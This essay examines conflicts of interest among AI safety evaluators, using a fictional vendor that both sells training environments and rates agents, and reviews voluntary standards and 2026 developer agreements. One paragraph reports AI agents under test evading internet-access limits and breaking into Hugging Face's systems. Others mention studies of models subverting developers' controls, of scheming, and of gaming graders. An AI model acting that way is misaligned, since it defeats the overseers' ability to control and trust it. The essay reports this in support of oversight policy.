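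Accenture has other business with Anthropic. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Accenture also helps companies and governments adopt AI, so a finding that Claude was unsafe could be awkward for its consultants and their clients. Accenture would still have these interests if a pool took over Anthropic's payments.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the standard that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive easily without Anthropic as a customer. However, Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the evaluation, and Faculty's managers may depend much more on this one contract. The SEC made the same distinction between an accounting firm and the partner in charge of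 a large client.

### Objections to a pool

A pool costs money, especially if it pays for repeat evaluations. If the fictional developer's rating costs $300,000 and the fund repeats one in five ratings at full price, the average cost rises to $360,000, before administrative costs. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. Nobody can make a similar estimate for AI yet. The cost is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for large developers, since a company with $600 million of capital spending would cover the $300,000 fee under the 0.05% formula. A startup that builds its agent on someone else's model may be unable to afford the same fee, which is why Kalkar and colleagues want a sliding scale.

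Matching could also be slow. If assessors must write detailed plans for a committee to compare, the developer may have replaced its agent before the evaluation starts. The Gujarat researchers avoided this delay by drawing auditors from a list at the start of the year. An AI fund could keep a list of qualified assessors for each kind of work and draw one as soon as a developer submitted an agent. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn about a client. Longer assignments would save time in AI too, but they would give the assessor more time to grow close to the developer.

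Developers could also gain influence over the fund itself, which is a more difficult problem. A voluntary fund is especially vulnerable because a contributor can threaten to leave. Meta set up a trust to pay for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, and gave the trust $130 million for the first six years. The trust holds the members' contracts but still relies on Meta for more money. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring together their fund's founders and provide the first money, which would give developers considerable influence over its early design.

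Kalkar and colleagues would make the fees compulsory, have a public body approve the budget, and keep both developers and assessors out of the fund's governance. These rules would help, but developers could still lobby the body that decides which assessors are qualified. If that body approved only lenient assessors, picking one at random would achieve nothing.

The final objection is that too few people have the expertise to assess AI agents. Many firms in Gujarat could measure particles in a chimney, which is a standard procedure. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that dedicated organizations probably had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI. For some questions, there may be only two capable assessors, and choosing between them at random would help little if both needed the same developer's cooperation for their research. A fund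 could pay to train new assessors, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, but this would take years. In the meantime, the fund could start with common products such as customer-service agents, which more people know how to test.

Accuracy pay would be particularly hard to copy. Two assessors should agree on whether an agent refunded the wrong amount, but they could honestly disagree about whether its identity checks are good enough. If their pay depended on agreeing, each would have a reason to give the answer it expected the other to give, even if it believed the agent was unsafe. A fund should therefore limit accuracy pay to results that someone can check against a database or another clear record.

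### The vendor's other sales

Like payment in advance, a pool would protect only the vendor's $300,000 rating fee, not its $4 million of environment sales. Under the earlier assumptions, a bad rating would cost the vendor an expected $2 million instead of $2.15 million, while inflating the rating would still cost it only $1 million.

An AI developer could even use the environment contract instead of the fee to reward leniency. Duflo and colleagues worried that plants might secretly pay auditors on the side. A developer wouldn't need secret payments, because it could openly buy more environments from a vendor that had rated it well, and nobody could easily prove that the rating was the reason. Drivers in New York could reward garages in a similar way, since the state fixed the price of the test but drivers could take their repairs anywhere.

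The fund could refuse to assign the vendor to any developer that buys the vendor's environments. The vendor might still be lenient toward developers it hoped to sell to, but it would no longer have $4 million at stake. The fund would have to know about the sales to apply this rule. It couldn't rely on the developer to object, since the developer benefits if its assessor is afraid to lose it as a customer.

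## Disclosure, internal firewalls and separate companies

A law could require the vendor to tell the fund and the public what it sells to the developers it rates. The vendor would keep both businesses and could run them as before. Two stronger measures change the company itself. A firewall separates staff, information and pay inside one firm, and a split turns the two businesses into separate companies.

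### Advisers who disclose a conflict

Disclosure is supposed to let readers discount a rating from an organization with a conflict of interest. This works only if readers know how much to discount the rating and if disclosure doesn't make the rating itself worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found problems with both conditions.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes in detail an experiment in which 147 students guessed the value of six jars of coins. Some students acted as advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others acted as estimators, who saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds and received an adviser's written suggestion. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. The researchers paid some advisers for accurate guesses too, but paid others more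 when the estimator guessed too high. For some of these conflicted advisers, a note in large bold type under the suggestion explained how the adviser was paid.

The jars held $18.16 on average. The table shows the average results.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
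| Suggestion minus adviser's own best guess | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4.00. Estimators who saw the disclosure strayed only about $2.50 further from the advice, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Their typical error grew. Their average guess was almost exactly right only because guesses that were too high for some jars offset guesses that were too low for others.

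Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Some may have expected estimators to discount the advice and exaggerated to compensate. Others may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. A tester at the fictional vendor could likewise feel less guilty about grading a doubtful identity check leniently if a note about the $4 million contract was going to appear beside the grade.

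Coin jars are an odd test of disclosure because students tended to undervalue them, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses near their campus. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 when they didn't disclose their conflict and $255,394 when they did. This time estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly. Years later, another researcher repeated the house experiment and again found that disclosure made advisers exaggerate more, but found little or no effect on the estimators. Across both versions, estimators still earned less when advisers disclosed.

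### When disclosure helps

None of these advisers could refuse the conflict, but Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled, while the people they advised saw only a corner of it. An adviser could choose to earn $5 if the other person's guess was accurate, or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. The share of advisers who chose the $10 option fell from 63% to 33% when they had to disclose their choice, and the share of accurate guesses rose from 14% to 35%.

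In a third experiment, 39% of advisers took the conflicted deal when there was no disclosure, 23% when disclosure was voluntary and 16% when it was compulsory. But when disclosure was voluntary, the people being advised learned if their adviser had chosen not to disclose, which readers of a real rating usually wouldn't.

The fictional vendor can also avoid its conflict by declining to rate its own customers. A disclosure rule would therefore do the most good if the vendor knew, before accepting a rating job, that its sales to that developer would appear on the first page. If there are no such sales, the vendor should state that in the rating, so that readers notice when a disclosure is missing. However, the vendor would be giving up a $300,000 fee or a $4 million contract, while Sah and Loewenstein's advisers gave up only a few dollars to look honest.

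Researchers also disagree about whether disclosure improves advice when the conflict is unavoidable. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discuss experiments in which disclosure improved advice because advisers had a reputation to protect or the people they advised could punish them. They object that these advisers knew the right answer within a narrow range, so anyone who gave advice outside it was provably lying. They argue that a biased doctor, by contrast, usually believes the advice. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the objection applies well to AI ratings, because a vendor that called a borderline agent "Very Good" could always say it had used its judgment.

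Deck and Tracy add in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. That might be true if retailers chose the assessor, but competition for developers' business could reward leniency, as it did among New York's garages.

Even an attentive retailer would have trouble using a disclosure. She can't tell from the $4 million figure whether to take two points or 20 off the agent's score of 92%. Researchers can do more with disclosures, as they did with those of the Indian rating agencies. AI vendors would have to disclose in comparable detail which developer bought what, for which kind of work, when and for how much. Developers want to keep their training plans secret, so a vendor could give a regulator the exact figures and publish only broad ranges.

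### Stock analysts and investment bankers

Investment banks in the 1990s had much the same conflict as a dual-role firm. Their analysts told the public which stocks to buy, while their bankers earned fees from the companies that issued those stocks. The ratio of "buy" to "sell" recommendations rose from about 6 to 1 early in the decade to about 50 to 1 by its end, according to figures that Cain cites. Less than a month before Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated it a "buy" or "strong buy".

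Ten investment firms settled with US regulators in April 2003, and two more settled in 2004. The first ten agreed to pay $487.5 million in penalties, give up $387.5 million in gains, and spend $432.5 million on independent research and $80 million on investor education, according to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003). The independent research matters here because it gave investors a second opinion from someone without banking clients.

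The settlement also put a firewall between analysts and bankers. They could communicate only with a chaperone present, according to Cook's *Time to Move On*. Cook runs FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, which later wrote similar rules for the whole industry. Those rules bar bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay. A firm can't pay analysts for helping its banking business, and analysts can't solicit that business.

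In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found that after the settlement and the related rules, optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative to investors, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common. Several rules took effect at about the same time, so the changes can't all be attributed to the firewall.

Many banks also changed their grading scales. Stulz, Birru and colleagues (2020) report in *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* that 85% of recommendations used a five-step scale before the settlement and fewer than 20% did afterwards. Most leading banks moved to three steps, and analysts began to mark their favorite stocks as "top picks". According to the article's working paper, top picks were more likely than ordinary "buy" recommendations to be stocks of the bank's own clients, but were also better investments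 on average. Bad top picks were more likely to serve the bank's strategic aims. Large institutions, unlike small investors, could tell good top picks from bad ones.

A firewalled AI vendor could develop a similar habit. Its testers might grade every agent fairly while the company picked its best customers for a "featured agent" list or a flattering case study. A rule on ratings would have to cover these promotions too, because a small shop is unlikely to know the difference between a promotion and a rating.

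In December 2025, the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining restrictions, and a court approved the change. The banks had argued that newer rules made the restrictions unnecessary, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025). Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, warned that Wall Street's research could become corrupt again. Cook replied that FINRA's rules cover more than 250 other firms and that the chaperones hadn't stopped everyone. In 2014, analysts at several firms under the settlement, and one at a firm outside it, improperly solicited business from a company planning to sell shares. FINRA punished both groups. Cook is defending his own organization's rules, but the case shows that a firewall needs someone outside the firm to enforce it.

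### Separate accounts and a duty to report

In 2020, Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, asked the four largest accounting firms to run their audit practices as nearly separate businesses by June 2024. Each firm kept its consulting business and its owners, but the audit practice got its own accounts and a board made up mostly of outsiders. Over time, audit partners as a group are not supposed to take home more than the audit practice earns.

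Separate accounts would reveal whether the fictional vendor's environment business subsidizes its safety ratings, which a ban on conversations would not. Suppose a rating costs $400,000 to produce and the developer pays $300,000. The environment business covers the other $100,000, perhaps because a cheap rating helps to sell environments. Under the British principles, the vendor couldn't cover that loss year after year, and its testers would get no share of the $4 million in environment sales.

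American law requires makers of children's products to have them tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts. The commission can accept a laboratory that the manufacturer owns only if it finds that the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. Such a laboratory must have procedures that protect its results from undue influence. It must tell the commission immediately if anyone tries to hide or influence a result, and its staff must be able to report such attempts in confidence.

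These duties would help an honest tester at the vendor. If a sales manager called to ask whether a grade was really final, the tester could report the call to someone with power over the company. But toy laboratories check products against published safety standards, so the commission can judge whether a result is correct. An AI regulator would often have no such standard for judging a disputed grade.

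### A firewall for training and testing

A bank's firewall mainly keeps bankers from influencing analysts. A dual-role firm also has to keep test material away from the people who build its training products. It would need to separate five things:

- **Task authors:** The people who write the test never write practice tasks, and they work from their own guidelines.
- **Code stores:** Training staff can't open the files that hold the test's tasks, graders and simulated software. The test also runs in a shop of its own.
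- **Pay:** Testers' salaries and bonuses don't depend on environment sales.
- **Managers:** Nobody responsible for environment sales can hire, promote or overrule a tester.
- **Customers:** Testers don't rate developers that bought training in the field being rated.

The first two measures reduce leaks, and the next two reduce the pressure on testers. Only the last prevents a firm from rating agents it was paid to train, and firms will resist it most because they would lose customers. Banks never faced an equivalent ban, since their analysts could still recommend the bankers' clients.

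Having separate authors write a new test with 400 tasks would cost $80,000 to $800,000 at the usual prices, which could exceed the whole rating fee. If the vendor used the test for ten developers, the cost would fall to between $8,000 and $80,000 per developer.

Without the rule on customers, a firewall protects the testers, but the vendor still has a conflict of interest because it would risk $4 million by publishing a bad grade. Its chief executive might be unable to change the grade but could still decide how many testers to hire, or close the rating unit. The Indian rating agencies had firewalls, yet their consulting customers got better ratings.

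A firewall would also have little practical effect at most environment startups. A bank can put analysts and bankers on different floors, but these startups are so small that the same few people may hire the testers, sell the environments and share the profits.

### EY's plan to split

In September 2022, the leaders of EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, decided to ask its partners to vote on splitting the firm. Most of the consultants would have left to form a separate, publicly traded company. The motive was largely commercial. Rules such as those in Sarbanes-Oxley stopped EY's consultants from selling many services to companies that EY audited, but a separate company could have sold to them freely.

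EY abandoned the plan in April 2023, after leaders of its American firm refused to go ahead. One major dispute was over the tax specialists. The consulting business wanted them because tax advice was profitable, while the auditors needed them to check their clients' tax figures.

A dual-role firm might want to split for the same reason. If a law barred it from rating its customers, its environment business could be worth more on its own. The firm would also face EY's problem with shared experts, such as the engineers who build simulated software and the lawyers or accountants who write tasks.

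Splitting the organization into separate training and testing companies would not undo past training. Both companies might start with copies of the same simulated shop and grader, so the testing company would have to build new ones. If the original investors kept shares in both companies, they would still lose money when a harsh rating drove away a customer who buys training environments. Regulators would have to make them sell their shares in one of the two and look for side agreements, such as a promise to recommend each other's products.

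The table shows what would still get through at each level, assuming that a developer remains free to buy both services.

| | Information | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Test tasks and graders can still reach training staff | The same person can write practice tasks and rate the agent | Testers can earn more when environment sales rise |
| Firewall | Testers may still know who the big customers are | Both units answer to the same top managers | The owners profit from both businesses |
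| Firewall with separate accounts and a board | Much the same | Outsiders oversee the testers, but the owners stay the same | Testers have no share in environment sales, but owners do |
| Separate companies | Old copies of the shop and grader remain in use | Former colleagues and shared contractors | Investors may own both, and the developer still pays for its rating |

Shared contractors are easy to overlook. Vendors often hire outside experts to write tasks, so the same lawyer could write practice tasks for the training company in March and test tasks for the certification company in June.

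### Are there enough experts to separate?

The strongest practical argument for tolerating firms that both train and certify agents is that few people can do either job well, and they are often the same people, as the remark about benchmark creators by one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggests. Strict separation would force them to choose, and if most chose training, which pays better, tests could get worse.

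In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) think it would be impractical and undesirable to exclude everyone with past connections to a leading developer from working as evaluators inside developers' offices, because too few people have the expertise. They would rather have evaluators disclose their connections, rotate between assessments and wait before taking a job with a developer they assessed. Where there are too few evaluators to rotate, colleagues who work outside the developer's offices could review the findings.

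This argument supports accepting evaluators with past ties to a developer, but it doesn't easily apply to a company with a current contract. An engineer who left OpenAI two years ago may have friends there, but she doesn't lose a $4 million contract if her report is unfavorable. Charnock and colleagues themselves want evaluators to avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess, and a contract of that size would surely count as one.

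The shortage may also be narrower than it looks. A founder told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard" and that managing them and checking their work is harder. If so, an independent assessor could find accountants and lawyers to write its tasks, but it might need years to learn to catch a task with a wrong answer or a grader that an agent can trick. It could get some of that experience from a vendor. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and joint teams when one auditor lacks expertise. For example, the vendor's engineers might check the simulated software for bugs while the assessor wrote the final tasks, kept them secret and decided the grade.

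For some specialized work, such as software that only a handful of engineers understand, even this may be impossible for now. Refusing to let the vendor rate such an agent could leave buyers with no outside assessment, or with one by people who don't know what to look for. That would justify a temporary exception with extra checks. The vendor should have to show that it looked for an assessor without a conflict and couldn't find one. It should publish its sales to the developer next to the grade, and a second organization should review its graders and a random sample of its decisions. That reviewer would need less expertise than someone building a test from scratch, because it is easier to notice that an agent gave a thief an address than to design the scenario that tests for it.

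The exception should also have an end date, and the vendor should have to train outside testers while it lasts. Otherwise the shortage could continue indefinitely. Nobody would invest in becoming an independent assessor while the vendor could keep certifying its own customers, so the vendor could truthfully report every year that it had looked for an alternative and found none.

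## What AI evaluators and developers have agreed to

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then promised to host embedded evaluators, whom Charnock and colleagues describe as outside assessors with access much like an employee's.

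Evaluators had already written some conflict-of-interest rules, and developers added their own that autumn. All are voluntary. Most would allow the fictional vendor to rate an agent it had helped train, and only one comes close to forbidding it.

### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve organizations that want to improve independent AI evaluation. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, founded and chairs it. The Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluators, in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

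Under AEF-1, an evaluator should be able to state that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control" over it, as quoted in Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). The vendor could probably state this truthfully, because the developer owns none of its shares and appoints none of its managers. The developer could cancel its $4 million contract with the vendor, but having that power isn't the same as exercising control. If the developer never mentions the contract during the rating, the vendor has nothing to report, even if every tester knows the contract could be lost.

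AEF-1 also rules out funding that depends on the results. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, applies this rule to all its work and reports publicly whether a developer paid for an assessment. The vendor would meet this requirement too, because it charges $300,000 whatever the rating and its environment contract doesn't mention the rating. But it could still lose environment sales if it gave a bad rating, so in practice its income depends on the rating.

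The rule would apply to a cruder arrangement, such as Surge AI's offer of payment by results, if Surge ran the test that measured those results.

The remaining conflicts only have to be disclosed. AEF-1 has specific questions about shares and about staff who work for the developer or its competitors, but the answers to these wouldn't reveal the environment contract. However, evaluators must also disclose any other "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and a contract worth 13 times the rating fee clearly qualifies. AEF-1 would therefore permit the vendor's rating if the vendor disclosed its sales. The experiments with coin jars suggest that disclosure might not make the rating more accurate.

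According to SecureBio, the standard also lets evaluators keep control of their methods, analysis and public report. This protects an evaluator from interference by a developer, but it doesn't address the case where a vendor both trains and certifies agents and would prefer not to publish a bad grade.

### "Other significant commercial business"

On September 18, 2026, the Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Its more than 100 initial signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, all signing in a personal capacity. They want embedded evaluators to refuse any payment that depends on their findings, as under AEF-1. They also say that frontier AI companies, the developers of the most advanced models, should not own or govern these evaluators, and that evaluators "should not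 have other significant commercial business with them".

No other voluntary rule fits the vendor's problem this closely. The signatories don't want evaluators to have the other business at all, so disclosing it wouldn't be enough. Unlike the SEC's ban and ISO/IEC 17065, the rule applies regardless of what the evaluator sells, so $4 million of coding environments counts as "other business" just as much as $4 million of simulated shops.

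The answer then depends on what "significant" means, which the letter doesn't define. Suppose two vendors each have a $4 million contract and a $300,000 rating fee. One has yearly revenue of $10 million and the other has $1 billion. Each earns 90% of its revenue from frontier AI companies, roughly the share that Mercor gets from AI developers.

| Measure | Vendor with $10 million in revenue | Vendor with $1 billion in revenue |
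|---|---|---|
| The contract as a share of all revenue | 40% | 0.4% |
| The contract compared with the rating fee | 13 times the fee | 13 times the fee |
| Sales to all frontier AI companies as a share of revenue | 90% | 90% |

If "significant" meant that an evaluator gets more than 5% of its revenue from the developer it assesses, only the large vendor could rate the agent. If the contract were instead compared with the rating fee, as in California's rule for climate verifiers, it would be significant for both vendors. The large vendor could fairly reply that it would survive losing one customer, but the loss might matter more to the manager responsible for that customer.

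The last row matters because "them" in the signatories' sentence refers to frontier AI companies in general, so an evaluator embedded at Anthropic arguably shouldn't have significant business with OpenAI either. On this reading, neither vendor could be an embedded evaluator anywhere. If the sentence covered only the company being assessed, each vendor could evaluate developers that buy nothing from it.

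It is also unclear whether past sales count. A vendor that had helped train the agent might have no commercial business with the developer if its contract had just ended.

An evaluator could also buy from a developer instead of selling to it, as Accenture does with Anthropic's programming agent. The signatories presumably meant to cover this, since "business with" a company can mean buying from it or selling to it.

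A clause about money can also fail to cover the self-review threat. At the usual prices, 50 training tasks would cost $10,000 to $100,000. Few companies would call that significant, even if no other tasks taught the agent to verify customers. The Forum could fix this by banning the sale of training material for the behavior under evaluation, whatever the price, and keeping the "significant" threshold for everything else.

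The signatories also want funding arrangements that assure evaluators they will be paid even if their conclusions are unflattering. A contract signed in advance could do this for an evaluator that earns only a fee. To protect the vendor in the same way, the developer would have to commit to several years of environment purchases that it couldn't cancel. That would ease the pressure on the vendor's testers only until the renewal date approached.

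The letter covers only evaluators who work inside frontier AI companies. The strictest of the voluntary rules therefore doesn't apply to ratings or rankings that vendors produce from their own offices, such as the fictional vendor's rating and the rankings that Mercor and Surge AI publish, or to certificates sold the same way.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an agreement at the White House titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", have an "independent external auditor" assess whether those controls work, and have a committee of board members review the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says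 top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the steps are voluntary, though the accord left open the possibility of making them law later.

The promise of an "independent" auditor includes no test of independence, such as a limit on shares, fees or other sales. If Meta hired Scale AI as its auditor, or Nvidia hired Mercor, each would be choosing a company it had invested in. Many people would object, but it would be hard to show that the promise had been broken. Meta's stake would probably disqualify Scale under the Forum's letter, although the signatories didn't specify how large a stake counts as ownership.

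The fictional vendor could also become an auditor under the accord. It would then have to judge the developer's controls rather than rate an agent. For example, it might check whether the developer reliably stops agents that reveal customers' addresses. If the developer counted safety training in the vendor's own environments as one of its controls, the vendor would be auditing something it had sold.

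Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of the month. The White House published the deadline on December 3, so a company without an auditor had four weeks to find one. A vendor that already works with the company would be a convenient choice, because it knows the staff and has signed the company's confidentiality agreements. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

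By January 31, the companies aim only to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The committees could help limit conflicts of interest if they also had to approve what a company buys from its auditor, as audit committees do under Sarbanes-Oxley.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic gave six people from METR employee-like access in October. Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can have some information removed.

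Anthropic's rule that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they assess is less strict than the Forum's "significant" standard. The vendor with $10 million in revenue would struggle to claim that it didn't depend on a customer that supplied 40% of it. The vendor with $1 billion could easily make that claim, so Anthropic could hire it to evaluate Claude and keep buying its environments. The larger vendor would also be more likely to have trained the agent in many fields, and so to end up evaluating its own work.

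On November 5, 2026, METR published an early result of its new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

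Anthropic's agreement with METR gave Anthropic the right to remove any non-public information. No one has reported that METR sells environments, but the same terms could cause trouble for an evaluator that does. The list of environments a developer buys is non-public, so the developer could cite a legitimate commercial reason for asking the evaluator to delete the disclosure of its own conflict of interest. Agreements like this one should exempt the evaluator's business ties from redaction.

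### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the access as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

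Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the agreement's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. They accept no payment, although OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and office space. They may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask them to remove other non-public information. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused, and it will use AEF-1 to describe the conditions it worked under.

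OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest. A developer has good reasons to screen visitors who will see its secrets, especially those with ties to a competitor, such as someone who owns Anthropic shares. But OpenAI would have much less reason to object to a conflict that favors it, such as an evaluator's hope of getting a job there.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI examining, among other things, whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on several studies, including one that tested OpenAI's anti-scheming training and the experiments on models that learn what their grader rewards. That earlier work creates a mild self-review threat, though Apollo didn't sell OpenAI the training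 it will examine.

Goodfire's agreement looks least like an independent assessment. The company analyzes what happens inside AI models, and it will help OpenAI with "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make their models safer, though Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this seems a lot like contract work.

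Goodfire's work may be very useful, and it need not cause a conflict. A conflict would start if Goodfire helped repair a model and then vouched for that model's safety. OpenAI calls all four organizations assessors, so a reader could easily assume that they are equally independent of the product.

Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds those shares, OpenAI's main competitor owns part of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire could therefore have reason to be harsh on OpenAI to please an investor, or lenient to keep a possible buyer interested. Nothing public suggests that it has done either, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any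 control over Goodfire.

It is unclear from the four agreements whether OpenAI would accept the fictional vendor, but Goodfire's role shows that OpenAI will call an organization an assessor even if its main job is to help improve the models.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

In October, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that many people questioned how independent AI evaluators are. In November, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) made the case for doubting their independence in much more detail. It traced how wealthy people invest in AI companies and give to charities that fund evaluators, and how staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, was once its chief operating officer and advised Transluce when it started. He also co-founded AIUC, the company that certifies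 and insures AI agents.

Bak-Coleman expected people to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charities and that former employees have sold theirs. He answered that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that the public would hardly trust an evaluator of oil companies with similar ties. He has a point about appearance, but a donor's influence is less direct than a customer's. A foundation rarely bases a grant on one agent's grade, whereas a developer can cancel a contract the week after a bad grade.

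People involved with the Forum contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1. In December he published a second post about gaps he had found in it.

Bak-Coleman's clearest example is the question of whether staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. METR's November assessment of Anthropic included someone who was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR recorded "No". He also found that a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI later co-wrote Transluce's evaluation of an OpenAI model, and that a former OpenAI employee worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI.

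The quoted wording supports him, since the question has no look-back period. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months. However, his source for the job talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report. METR evidently told its readers more than the employment question required, perhaps because of the general duty to disclose conflicts. METR deserves credit for that, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same "No" and disclosed nothing more. Brundage and colleagues had asked for cooling-off periods in both directions nearly a year earlier.

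Bak-Coleman is also right that AEF-1 bars control only by the company under evaluation. If a competitor controlled the evaluator, the standard would require disclosure of the competitor's shares but wouldn't forbid the work. He contrasts this with two American heart associations' rules for medical guidelines, which let someone with ties to the maker of a competing drug join the discussion but not vote on the related recommendations. An AI assessor could similarly let a colleague with ties to a competing developer explain a test result but not decide the grade.

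AEF-1 covers shares held by a spouse or dependent. He argues that none of its specific questions would reveal that an evaluator had given shares to a sister, or that a donor had a stake in an AI company. The general duty might cover both cases, but an evaluator would first have to recognize the conflict, and may not know what its donors own.

He adds that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. The Forum's letter goes further here, because its signatories want protection from retaliation. That protection would be hard to enforce, since a developer can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason.

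These examples all involve shares, donors, relatives or careers, and none involves an evaluator that sold the developer its training. The most likely explanation is that the organizations in the debate are mostly research groups that don't sell training environments, so nobody has had to defend such a sale. The companies that do sell them mostly publish rankings, which has kept them out of the debate.

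The vendor would still fail a test in METR's conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes in his November post. METR's staff have to write down the details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". A retailer would almost certainly lose that much trust on learning that the vendor had written the agent's training tasks and earned $4 million a year from its developer.

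Tests like this depend on the evaluator asking the question honestly, so AEF-1 would still need a specific checklist entry. There, the evaluator could disclose whether it or a related company has ever sold training tasks, environments or graders that shaped the system, which behaviors they covered, and how much the developer paid. The entry should also cover any earlier model the system builds on. A vendor that answered yes would have to explain, next to the grade, why anyone should trust its judgment of those behaviors.

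## What laws on AI auditors require

A developer that breaks a law risks a fine, not just the embarrassment of breaking a promise to evaluators or the White House. In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on who may audit AI companies. Congress is considering several bills, and the European Union has its own rules. Neither state's law mentions training environments, so how they apply to the fictional vendor depends on how people read general phrases such as "financial interest" and "own work".

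Most of these rules wouldn't affect the vendor's rating business, because they cover audits that a law requires or audits of controls that a company needs to obey a law. None of them requires a retailer's customer-service agent to have a safety rating.

### California's official title for assessors

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026, but their main requirements start later. SB 813 creates an official title that assessors can apply for, and AB 1405 restricts who may sell certain audits.

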